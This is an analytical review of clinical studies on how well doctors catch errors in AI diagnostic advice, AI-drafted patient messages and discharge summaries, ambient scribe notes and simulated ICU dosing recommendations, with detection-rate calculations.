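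The danger discussed so far is that doctors trust a chatbot too much, but in the best-known trial of chatbots and diagnosis, they may have trusted it too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases, which were based on real patients and had never been publicly released. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the other half had only the usual resources. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent when a researcher gave it the same cases with a carefully written prompt.

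If the chatbot alone does that much better, a doctor's review may make its answers worse. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, and Sánchez notes that Goh's team also considered whether physicians had stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial tested none of these explanations. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4. Participants had to write out three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and up to three next steps, and they earned nothing for a blank. A doctor with ten minutes for a case may leave blank some boxes that a chatbot would fill in seconds.

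The participants did their work in late 2023, but in later trials doctors with AI have tended to do better than doctors without it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians used a system that compared their assessment with the AI's and commented on where the two disagreed. Clinicians were right 85 percent of the time when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it gave it second, compared with 75 percent with the usual resources, according to a summary of the trial. Doctors with AI still do not reliably beat the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of this work, notes that the combination had no clear advantage over the AI alone, either with the collaborative system or with GPT-4 in a later trial of treatment decisions.

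Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment recorded each physician's answer before and after CORA's advice, so it shows both when physicians rejected good advice and when they accepted bad advice. With CORA, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The counts in the paper imply that CORA was right in about 87.5 percent of the same 736 decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. In 61 decisions, the physician was wrong and did not adopt CORA's correct answer, more than three times the 17 decisions in which a physician gave up a correct answer after CORA gave a wrong one.

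That is a serious argument against simply telling doctors to be more suspicious, but a weaker one for removing them. The questions came from multiple-choice collections, some of which may have been in the model's training data. Llama 4, the model family behind CORA's answers in the physician experiment, scored 62.2 percent with CORA's search on open-ended questions from newer case reports. Open-ended questions are harder for anyone, so only part of that drop reflects unfamiliar material, but a hospital can't assume that a tool will do as well with its patients as it did on a benchmark. The physicians also kept a correct answer 31 times when CORA's advice was wrong, and copying CORA would have turned each of those answers into an error.

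The first Lahore trial gives an idea of how much a doctor's review helps when a tool fails badly. The faulty set of recommendations put the wrong diagnosis first in three of six cases, so a doctor who copied it would have been right at most half the time. The doctors who received it were right 76 percent of the time.

### Suspicion in general and suspicion of one answer

Training and warnings can make a doctor more suspicious of a tool in general, but that alone won't show her which answers to suspect. If she rejects more of its advice indiscriminately, she will reject good answers too. In the dermatology experiment, when only CORA or only the physician was right, it was CORA more than three times as often. Training will improve detection only to the extent that it teaches doctors to tell good answers from bad ones, for example by checking whether a cited source supports the diagnosis for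 this patient.

Having physicians make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's can also help. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, and that explanations had a particularly strong effect when they came first. A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis first will at least notice when the chatbot's differs. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who saw the AI second scored only three points lower, a gap that may be due to chance. Some of that gap could also come from deference, which raises scores as long as the AI is usually right.

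Limited evidence from ordinary care offers some reassurance that doctors don't copy a chatbot's views wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a randomised trial that compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who did not. The trial found no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatments. The comparison doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

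In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant that suggested diagnoses as they talked. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6 percent of the time with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it. Consultations with the assistant took about a tenth longer. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

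The assistant also ran in the background of consultations where doctors could not see it, so the researchers could count how often a doctor independently made the same mistake. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8 percent of the time if she could see it and 38.8 percent if she could not. The gap may be due to chance, but deference cannot explain the 38.8 percent, because those doctors never saw the suggestion. If a doctor who has already made the same mistake consults the assistant, its agreement will look like confirmation, and a reminder that AI makes mistakes gives her no particular reason to doubt it. She needs other evidence, such as a test result or the opinion of a colleague who has examined the patient.

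## AI-drafted patient messages and discharge papers: which errors survive review

A drafting tool gives a doctor finished text, whereas a doctor who consults a chatbot about a diagnosis still has to write her own entry in the record. Her oversight of a draft consists of reading it before she signs or sends it. Patients and other clinicians then act on whatever she approves.

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that the COVID-19 pandemic drove a 157 percent increase in messages sent through patient portals (the secure websites where patients write to their clinic). The volume has stayed high, and answering the messages often takes clinicians past their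 regular hours. The AI tool drafts a reply, and a clinician edits it, sends it or writes her own.

### Four planted errors

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Each physician reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each reply before "sending" it to a fictitious patient. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors.

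One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with classic signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood.

Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, who on average missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five addressed the child's ketoacidosis. Only one physician caught and corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty message.

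Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft unedited. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 failed to deal adequately with each error. So for each faulty draft, at least four physicians edited the text without adequately correcting the error. Some of them may have noticed a problem and corrected it badly, so the true detection rate could be a little higher than one third.

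A careful proofreader could find a misspelled medicine from the draft alone, but not the missed ketoacidosis, because every sentence about stomach viruses might be true. To find that error, she would have to go back to the parent's message and work out what was wrong with the child, which is most of the work of answering without a draft. The physicians did poorly on both kinds of error, so lack of medical knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

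In a survey after the exercise, 19 of the 20 physicians nevertheless called the drafts helpful, 18 said they trusted the AI's performance, 16 said it reduced their mental workload and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use. Since only one physician had caught every error, at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a faulty message. Calling the drafts helpful was reasonable, because 14 of the 18 contained no planted error. But the physicians could not take account of errors they had missed, so a hospital that relies on staff surveys to judge whether its drafts are safe could be reassured while its staff are letting dangerous ones through.

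The exercise was small, and the patients were invented. Doctors may read more carefully when a real child is ill, and they may know the family. But these physicians knew that researchers would look at their replies. All of them worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the sound drafts may have made the physicians less alert to errors in the faulty ones. That effect could be stronger in a clinic, where probably far fewer than four in 18 drafts would be faulty.

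### How many faulty messages go out

A clinic can estimate how many faulty messages reach its patients with a short formula:

**Faulty messages sent = drafts × share faulty × (1 − detection rate)**

Suppose doctors handle 200 drafts, 5 percent of which are faulty, and catch one third of the faulty ones. They would then send about 6.7 of the 10 faulty drafts (200 × 0.05 × 2/3).

| Situation | Drafts used | Share faulty | Detection rate | Faulty messages sent |
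|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200 | 5% | 1/3 | 6.7 |
| Tool makes half as many errors | 200 | 2.5% | 1/3 | 3.3 |
| Doctors catch twice as many | 200 | 5% | 2/3 | 3.3 |
| Doctors use one draft in five | 40 | 5% | 1/3 | 1.3 |

The 5 percent figure is invented for illustration, and a real one would depend on the tool, the patients and what the clinic counts as a fault. In a 2024 simulation that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors judged that about 7 percent of GPT-4's draft replies to 100 hypothetical cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. Newer models may do better.

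Applying the one-third figure from Biro and colleagues to a clinic assumes that doctors there would catch errors at the same rate, even though faulty drafts are rarer than in the study. The calculation also assumes that doctors correct every error they catch and add none of their own, and it gives a misspelled medicine the same weight as a missed emergency. A clinic that cares most about emergencies should estimate those errors separately, with their own detection rate.

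In practice, doctors use only a small share of the drafts, while the starting case assumes they use all of them. In three live programmes in Hu and colleagues' review, clinicians initially used between 12 and 20 percent. If they used one in five and were as likely to use a faulty draft as a sound one, 1.3 faulty messages would reach patients for every 200 drafts.

Clinicians in live programmes also seem to edit more than the physicians in the simulation. In a programme that began with 27 physicians, clinicians used 2.6 percent of drafts with little or no editing. Another team found that doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, saved no time replying and wrote longer answers. Some kept the draft's pleasantries and rewrote the substance. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth-led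 analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations found that drafts often missed the clinical context and needed editing.

Low use of the drafts limits the harm but is a poor safeguard, because a doctor may discard a draft for its tone, regardless of whether its advice is safe. Use can also grow quickly. In the programme that began with 27 physicians, it rose from 17.5 to 35.8 percent at follow-up, after nurses had joined. If the share of faulty drafts and the detection rate stayed the same, doubling use would double the number of faulty messages sent.

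### Discharge papers at a children's emergency department

A doctor checking a discharge summary has more to compare it with than one answering a message, because she has the record of the visit and may have written much of it. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a paediatric emergency department, reported in an October 2026 medRxiv preprint. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents that staff assembled from standard templates or that a language model drafted for a clinician to check. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

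The trial mainly tested whether AI drafts helped families understand what had happened and what to do next. The drafts made no apparent difference. The results on errors in the drafts, and what the clinicians did about them, are more useful for oversight.

The clinicians removed 18 of the 22 additions the model had made without support in the record (82 percent), but they caught only six of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27 percent). The same staff were checking the same kind of document in both cases. A single detection rate for a hospital's reviewers would hide this difference.

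An unsupported addition probably stands out because the clinician doesn't remember it. If a draft mentions a scan that the child never had, she is likely to wonder where it came from. A wrongly expanded abbreviation may be easier to miss because it appears where she expects to read a similar term. For example, "OM" can stand for otitis media (a middle-ear infection) or osteomyelitis (a bone infection). A doctor who typed "OM" knows which she meant and may skim the expansion without noticing that it is wrong.

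A wrong expansion in the final document is also harder for the next reader to question. A family doctor who sees "OM" in a letter can use the rest of the letter to work out what it means, or ring the hospital if she is unsure. If the letter says "osteomyelitis", she has no indication that the original note was ambiguous.

The surviving errors may have done little damage. Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in the 117 final records written for physicians. Many wrong expansions are probably harmless, because the reader can tell from context what the doctor meant or the phrase does not affect treatment.

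58 AI-assisted records are too few to rule out a rare serious error. A common rule of thumb is that if an event has not occurred in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is about 5 percent for 58 records. The trial also took place in a single centre, did not measure the children's health after discharge, and left out nearly a quarter of those it had randomised. The trial's strongest contribution is the contrast between the two kinds of error.

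### What an edit count measures

Clinicians in the trial edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts (83 percent) but missed 16 of the 22 wrong expansions. The edit rate alone could therefore mislead a manager about how carefully they reviewed the drafts.

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many errors the drafts contained. An edit log records only the changes people made, and it mixes corrections with stylistic changes. One doctor might rewrite three sentences of a draft for style and miss a wrong dose, while another doctor with the same draft corrects only the dose. Counting edits would make the first doctor look like the more thorough reviewer. Yesil therefore recommends that hospitals compare unedited drafts with final records to find the errors that persist.

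An experiment by Small and colleagues shows how widely the amount of editing can differ from the amount of error. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025) reports that ten resident physicians edited summaries of 100 hospital stays. Each stay had one summary written by a language model and one by a clinician, and the residents did not know which was which. They had 10 minutes to review the patient's record and three minutes to edit.

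The residents changed 32 percent of the characters in the AI's accounts and 45 percent in the clinicians'. Senior hospital doctors, who also did not know who had written what, then judged the edited versions. They found the AI's accounts more complete but with more confabulations (invented statements). The residents had edited the AI's accounts less even though these contained more confabulations, perhaps because AI prose tends to be tidy and gave them less reason to look closely.

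Subramanian and Rosner point out that 10 minutes may have been too short to find subtle errors in the records of unfamiliar patients. A doctor who had looked after the patient all week would probably do better, but many hospitals hand patients between teams, and the doctor who signs the summary may have met the patient that morning. The experiment is a fair test of that doctor's situation, though it didn't vary the time limit, so it can't show how much extra time would help.

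Edits in ordinary practice are just as hard to interpret. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI scribe drafts with the final notes for 200 consultations at the University of California, Irvine. The 73 clinicians worked in 33 specialties and used two commercial scribes. The researchers grouped the changes into 713 edited passages and recorded what each one concerned.

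Clinicians changed clinical content as well as wording. Forty percent of the edited passages involved tests, procedures or orders, 30 percent symptoms, 27 percent medicines and 26 percent diagnoses; a passage could fall into several groups. Clinicians corrected the side of the body, changed a hospital admission to an emergency visit, and softened "due to" to "likely due to".

This is good evidence that clinicians read scribe notes and care about their content, but it doesn't show how many errors they caught. The researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the figures leave out notes signed unchanged. They also had no recordings of the consultations and did not check whether the drafts or final notes were correct. A doctor who changes a dose may be correcting the scribe, adding a detail she never said aloud, or making a mistake of her own.

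In one of their examples, a draft said that a patient took "one pump" of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, twice a day, and the clinician changed this to 500 mg. The error is easy to spot because "one pump" looks wrong to any doctor who knows the drug. If the scribe had written 750 mg, the note would have looked normal, and the clinician could have caught the mistake only by remembering or looking up the patient's dose.

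Abbreviations appeared in 4.5 percent of the edited passages. Given the paediatric trial, this low figure could mean either that the scribes rarely got abbreviations wrong or that the clinicians rarely noticed when they did.

### Does review improve a draft?

Review may still be useful. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) measured its value more directly, by having specialists rate documents before and after doctors edited them. In the trial, seventeen doctors at Kyoto University Hospital wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated eye patients. Eight edited AI drafts, and nine wrote the documents themselves. The specialists gave each document an overall score from 0 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced.

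| | Unedited AI draft | Doctor alone | AI draft edited by doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

Doctors' edits raised the AI drafts' scores by 1.8 points for summaries and 2.7 for referral letters. The edited drafts also scored higher than documents doctors wrote alone, although for summaries that difference could be due to chance.

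Reviewing AI drafts may not save doctors time. Doctors with a draft finished their summaries about a minute sooner on average but took nearly a minute longer over referral letters, and either difference could be due to chance. A hospital that buys a drafting tool to save time may expect doctors to review drafts faster than they did in Kyoto, where review worked.

The trial was a small pilot, and only one specialist rated each case. The score covers style and usefulness as well as accuracy, so a document can gain two points and still contain a wrong dose. Six of the 17 participants were junior residents, too few to tell whether experience changes how much a doctor gains from a draft.

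### What the draft leaves out

Stanford researchers tested a tool called MedAgentBrief in a working hospital and collected doctors' reports of its errors. The tool drafts the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. April Liang, a hospital doctor and one of the researchers, estimates that a summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes to write (Stanford University, 2026). The trial ran for ten weeks on a 24-bed unit, and 384 patients went home during that time. Each night the tool wrote a new draft for every patient and emailed it to the doctor in charge.

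A conference abstract, *MedAgentBrief*, reports that the 11 doctors used the AI draft, with edits, for 219 of the 384 discharges (57 percent). In the 100 drafts they gave feedback on, they reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations (invented content) in 2. They judged that 88 of the 100 would have had no potential for harm if left unedited. Of the other 12, they thought one was likely to cause moderate harm, two were likely or extremely likely to cause mild harm, and nine were unlikely to cause even mild harm.

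These figures from real patients are encouraging, but they include only the errors that doctors noticed and reported. If a doctor overlooked an omission, the draft was counted as complete. Doctors had not used 12 of the 100 drafts with feedback, so the feedback covers 88 of the 219 drafts they did use. There is no report of whether the other 131 contained errors.

The tool's design may partly explain its low rate of hallucination. According to TechTarget, a technology news publisher, the tool checked its draft against the patient's notes in date order and added citations to reduce hallucinations. A doctor who doubts a sentence can follow its citation to the original note. But the tool can't add a citation for something it left out, so doctors have no similar way to check for omissions.

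Omissions are also harder to find than inventions for a more basic reason. A doctor can look for inventions by checking each statement in the draft against the record, but to look for omissions she has to go through the record and check whether each important item is in the draft. After a long stay, the record may contain dozens of notes by different people, and reading them all is the work the tool was supposed to save her. In practice she will probably rely on her memory of the patient, which helps least if she took over the case that day.

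Readers often notice an invented detail because it conflicts with something else in the text, but an omission usually creates no conflict. A discharge summary that leaves out a blood test due next week reads as smoothly as one for a patient who doesn't need the test.

Doctors who use ambient scribes also report omissions more than other serious faults. In a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, 238 doctors used one of two scribes or took notes as usual over about 72,000 consultations. According to HealthDay's *Background AI Scribe Can Help Doctors During Patient Visits* (2025), doctors said the AI's notes occasionally contained significant inaccuracies, most often omissions of important information. Omissions are hard to spot, so there were probably more than the doctors reported.

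Independent raters are in a better position to find them. HealthDay's *ACP* (2026) describes a comparison in the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans. Eleven AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes from the same recordings of five standardised consultations, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, and of the ten qualities rated, the gap was largest for thoroughness. But clinicians had not yet corrected the scribes' notes, so the comparison is better evidence of how much work reviewers face than of how well they do it.

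Doctors also leave details out of discharge summaries. UA.News' *Doctors chose AI discharge summaries in 95% of cases* describes a Stony Brook University study in which reviewers compared AI-written and human-written summaries for 60 complicated hospital stays of one to three weeks. The reviewers found fewer omissions in the AI versions and preferred them in 95 percent of cases. Both sets contained errors, and the severity and likelihood of potential harm did not differ significantly between them. A doctor who rejects the AI draft for a long stay and writes her own summary may therefore leave out more than the tool did.

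Editing can also remove content that the tool included. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports on a South Korean experiment in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes with and without AI drafts. The unedited drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.23 for the drafts that physicians had edited and 4.03 for the notes they wrote without AI. The physicians may have cut unnecessary details or important ones, and either kind of cut would look like active review in an edit log.

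### When later notes copy the error

An error that survives review becomes part of a signed document that other clinicians have good reason to trust. Guo and colleagues warn that factual discrepancies in a plausible note are hard for later readers to detect and can spread if copied forward. Clinicians routinely copy from old notes because a patient's history and medicines may change little between visits.

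Suppose a scribe records a patient's blood thinner as 5 mg when the doctor said 2.5 mg, and the doctor signs the note. At the next visit, a nurse copies the list of medicines into a new note. A colleague includes the list in a referral to a surgeon, and the surgeon's letter repeats it. When the patient later goes into hospital, a summarising tool finds 5 mg in several documents and puts it in a draft, citing a signed note. The doctor who checks the citation finds that it supports the wrong dose.

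By then, one mishearing has produced several entries in the record that seem to confirm the dose independently. The doctor and the patient in the original consultation were best placed to catch the error. Later readers did not hear what was said, and the scribe's draft or the recording they could have used to check the dose may no longer exist.

More readers would help if each checked independently. If three readers each had a one in three chance of catching the error, it would get past all of them about 30 percent of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). But later readers are likely to check less because someone has already signed the note, and they have less to check it against. The error's real chance of getting through is probably well above 30 percent.

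An omission spreads in a similar way. If a scribe leaves out a drug allergy and the doctor doesn't notice, the allergy will also be missing from any copy of the note. An invented condition may be easier to catch, because a later reader could notice that the patient isn't being treated for it. That might happen with a false diagnosis of diabetes like the one that entered a London patient's record.

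These errors are therefore easiest to catch before the first signature. Guo and colleagues recommend teaching clinicians a fixed routine that starts with the riskiest details, rather than just telling them to review the draft. These details include the names and doses of medicines, the specifics of tests and procedures, the patient's identity and how certain each diagnosis is. Most AI scribes can't access the patient's chart, so they can't check such details even when the chart has the right answer.

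This kind of routine suits a tired or new doctor better than a request to be vigilant, because she can follow it without first suspecting an error. Comparing the note with the prescription would catch the wrong dose of blood thinner, but the routine would be less useful for catching a symptom that the scribe left out.

A doctor who discovers the wrong dose months later can correct her own note in a minute, but the referral, the surgeon's letter and the hospital summary will still list 5 mg. A tool that draws on those documents may put the error back into the next draft. She needs someone to trace and correct the copies, and someone to find out whether the scribe has mistranscribed the same dose for other patients.

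## Unsafe dosing advice in a simulated intensive care unit: who stops it and who asks for help

A doctor usually checks a discharge summary alone, but a hospital doctor who is unsure how to treat a patient can ask a more senior colleague, who may catch an AI error the first doctor missed. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) measured how often doctors ask for this help and how often they stop dangerous advice themselves.

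In a simulation suite at Imperial College London, 38 intensive care physicians each saw six simulated patients with sepsis, which can lower blood pressure until the organs get too little blood. Doctors treat this with fluid through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can be fatal.

For each patient, the physician read the handover note and the chart, looked at a working monitor and examined a mannequin. She prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour, rated her confidence, and said whether she would like a senior doctor's support (or a second opinion, if she was senior herself). A screen then showed the AI's recommended doses and some explanations. She said how far she agreed, prescribed again, and could again ask for help. Finally, the researchers asked whether she would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about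 to give them automatically. They asked this separately from agreement because a doctor may disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, without a real AI system. Each physician received four safe and two unsafe recommendations, for a total of 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice. The first recommendation was always safe, so that physicians would begin with some trust in the tool. One patient was a 33-year-old woman with infected, leaking heart valves. In the safe version, the AI recommended 0.02 micrograms of noradrenaline (a vasopressor) per kilogram per minute. In the unsafe version, it recommended 0.47, along with nine times as much fluid. For other patients, the unsafe dose was too low. For example, a man in septic shock from pneumonia would have received no vasopressor and almost no fluid.

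### What the physicians stopped

Physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29 percent of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). Their detection rate for unsafe advice was far higher than the one third for doctors using AI-drafted replies to patients.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 92 percent, for unsafe advice that clinicians "rejected". This figure includes about seven cases in which the physician did not stop the advice but did ask for a senior opinion. The abstract compares it with 29 percent for safe advice, which counts only stops, so the two figures are not comparable. Physicians asked for a senior opinion after 36 percent of safe recommendations, so the share of safe advice that they either stopped or asked about must be between 36 and 65 percent, depending on how often they did both.

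A physician who stops a dose may still be swayed by it. Physicians changed their own prescriptions in 46 percent of trials after seeing the AI's. Festor and colleagues measured the AI's influence as the share of the distance that a physician moved towards its advice:

**Influence = (final dose − first dose) / (AI's dose − first dose)**

If a physician first plans 0.05 micrograms of noradrenaline, sees the AI recommend 0.45 and settles on 0.15, the influence is 0.10/0.40, or 25 percent. She might well stop the AI from giving 0.45, but she has still tripled her planned dose. Safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly in influence. But vasopressor prescriptions shifted more after unsafe advice, by an average of 0.08 compared with 0.01 after safe advice, probably because the unsafe doses were much further from what physicians had planned. An 83 percent stop rate therefore doesn't mean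 83 percent of patients would have escaped the advice's effects.

### How many of the stops hit unsafe advice

When physicians stopped advice in the experiment, it was unsafe about 59 percent of the time (63 of 107 stops). That share depends heavily on how much of the advice is unsafe, and the researchers had made a third of it unsafe. If a real tool gave unsafe advice once in 100 recommendations and physicians behaved the same way, about 3 percent of their stops would be for unsafe advice.

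| | In the experiment | If 1 in 100 were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 228 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe | 76 | 10 |
| Unsafe and stopped (83%) | 63 | 8.3 |
| Safe | 152 | 990 |
| Safe but stopped (29%) | 44 | 287 |
| Share of stops that hit unsafe advice | 59% | 3% |

One in 100 is an invented figure, but work on a real tool suggests that it is about right. Imperial researchers had earlier built the AI Clinician, which recommends fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) checked its choices against four dangerous patterns, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. In the records of past intensive care patients, the tool's choices matched one of the patterns about 2 percent of the time, and so did the doctors' choices. If 2 percent of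 the advice were unsafe, between 5 and 6 percent of stops would block unsafe advice.

Even that 2 percent is uncertain. One of the patterns was giving little or no treatment for very low blood pressure, and doctors had done this at more than half of the points where blood pressure was that low. The researchers suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, which could be sound care. On the other hand, four patterns can't cover every way of getting a dose wrong.

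Physicians who had come to trust the tool would probably stop less than 29 percent of its safe advice. But if only 1 recommendation in 100 were unsafe, they would have to stop fewer than 1 in 100 safe recommendations, while still stopping 83 percent of unsafe ones, for half of their stops to be correct. Familiarity seems more likely to lower both rates.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found a similar pattern with a tool that was usually right. Clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw the AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they rejected it 104 times, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those cases. More experienced clinicians were right much more often when they rejected the AI's answer. Professors and senior residents were right in 25 of their 56 rejections, which leaves 8 of 48 for junior residents.

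Unlike an ear image, a sepsis dose often has no right answer. Nobody knows the best dose of fluid or vasopressor for a given patient, and the Imperial physicians' first prescriptions varied widely even though they had the same information. A physician who stopped a "safe" dose may have had a reasonable plan of her own. Stopping it would also have done the patient little harm, because the physician had already decided what to give instead. The harm would be greater if the tool prescribed better than doctors, as its designers hope such tools eventually will.

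So the 29 percent is not a rate of mistakes, but it does mean that a hospital could not measure how often its tool is dangerous by counting overrides.

### Where the physicians looked

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the 38. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself.

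Physicians gave little of that attention to the explanations beside it, which included the AI's prediction of how a change of dose would affect the patient's risk of death and a ranking of the data that had most influenced the recommendation. They looked at each explanation slightly more in unsafe cases (an average of 94 fixations against 75), but the sample was too small to show whether the difference was real. The study was also an unfair test of explanations. The researchers showed the same ones for a patient whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so a physician could not tell from the explanation alone which it was.

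Physicians also didn't look back at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. But intensive care nurses interviewed for *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* said they checked the monitor and reassessed the patient before acting on AI advice. One said, "I always feel that I must check everything." Nurses may be more careful than physicians, or people may describe more checking than they do. Nagendran and colleagues found no relation between how useful physicians rated each explanation and how much they had looked at it, which is a reason to be wary of self-reports.

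The physicians had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they didn't need to reopen the chart to recognise a dose 20 times as high. They might miss a subtler error without it. If the AI had recommended a dose that suits most patients with sepsis but not one with leaking heart valves, a physician who had forgotten about the valves would have to go back to the notes to find the problem.

### Asking a senior

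Junior physicians, those with less than five years in intensive care, asked for a second opinion 70 percent of the time, and senior physicians 28 percent. Juniors stopped 79 percent of the unsafe recommendations themselves, and seniors stopped 83 percent. (The rate reported for everyone is also 83 percent, which can't be the average of those two, so one of the three figures must be off by a case or two.) When Festor and colleagues counted requests for help as well as stops, juniors did at least as well as seniors, with 94 percent against 91. Chance could explain both the difference in stops and the difference in the combined rate.

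These percentages imply that juniors failed to stop about seven of their 34 unsafe recommendations and asked for help with five of those seven, which is almost exactly how often they asked for help in general. They seem to have caught those five errors because they asked about most patients, not because they sensed that something was wrong with these ones.

Unsafe advice prompted some requests for help. Across all 38 physicians, 40 percent wanted help before they saw the AI's recommendation. The share rose to 57 percent after unsafe advice and was 36 percent after safe advice. The physicians whose doses moved furthest towards unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked for help. But most of the protection would disappear if juniors no longer asked as a matter of routine. A junior who has to wake a consultant at home might ask about one patient in five. At that rate, juniors would have asked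 for help with one or two of the seven missed errors.

Physicians in the simulation only had to say that they wanted help, and the trial went on. They did not have to phone anyone, wait or risk irritating a colleague. No senior came, either. Festor and colleagues assume that a senior would most likely have rejected the unsafe dose, and the rise from 83 to 92 percent depends on this assumption. When senior physicians made the decision themselves in the experiment, they let through about one unsafe recommendation in six. If the seniors on call were no better, about one of the seven errors that physicians escalated without stopping would still have reached the patient.

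A senior doctor on the telephone could do worse than that, because she would depend on what the junior told her. The physicians in the simulation asked for support with a prescription. A junior who makes the same request on a ward may describe the patient and the intended dose without mentioning that an AI tool suggested it, and the senior would then have no reason to ask whether the tool was wrong.

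Festor and colleagues conclude that junior doctors should perhaps use some tools only when they can reach senior advice. That is sensible, but a hospital that adopted the rule would need to know how quickly its seniors respond at night, because an infusion can do harm within the hour that each prescription in the study covered.

### The nurse at the bedside

A researcher played the bedside nurse and, in one of each physician's two unsafe cases, made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. If the physician had stopped the AI's dose, the nurse pointed out that the AI had seen thousands more patients than the physician had, asked what new technology was for if nobody used it, and worried about what the family would say if something went wrong. If the physician had let the dose through, the nurse raised doubts about the AI instead.

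Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had stopped an unsafe dose but now agreed to let it through. So the nurse didn't persuade anyone who had accepted an unsafe dose to stop it, though probably only about six physicians had accepted one. The script also gave the nurse general arguments about technology and the law. A real nurse would be more likely to point to the blood pressure on the monitor, which is a much better argument.

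Real nurses also have more say over the dose than the nurse in this simulation did. Intensive care doctors usually set a blood pressure target and leave the nurse to adjust the drugs to reach it. Festor and colleagues had physicians choose the doses because that is what AI tools of this type recommend. If such tools come into use, nurses may be the first to notice a strange recommendation, and they will need someone to report it to.

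### Would it work on a real unit?

The high stop rate is encouraging, but nearly every feature of the experiment helped the physicians catch unsafe advice. Nagendran and colleagues chose extreme doses to find the lowest rate at which physicians might follow dangerous advice. Physicians would presumably stop moderate overdoses less often, and these may still harm a patient who receives them for many hours.

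Physicians also worked without anyone hurrying them or another patient deteriorating in the next bed, and they spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient.

A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so physicians usually saw one early in the session. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the tool on current patients. After each recommendation, a researcher asked whether they would stop it, which strongly hinted that some needed stopping. If a machine were really giving the drugs, physicians would have to think of interrupting it themselves, perhaps after months of never needing to.

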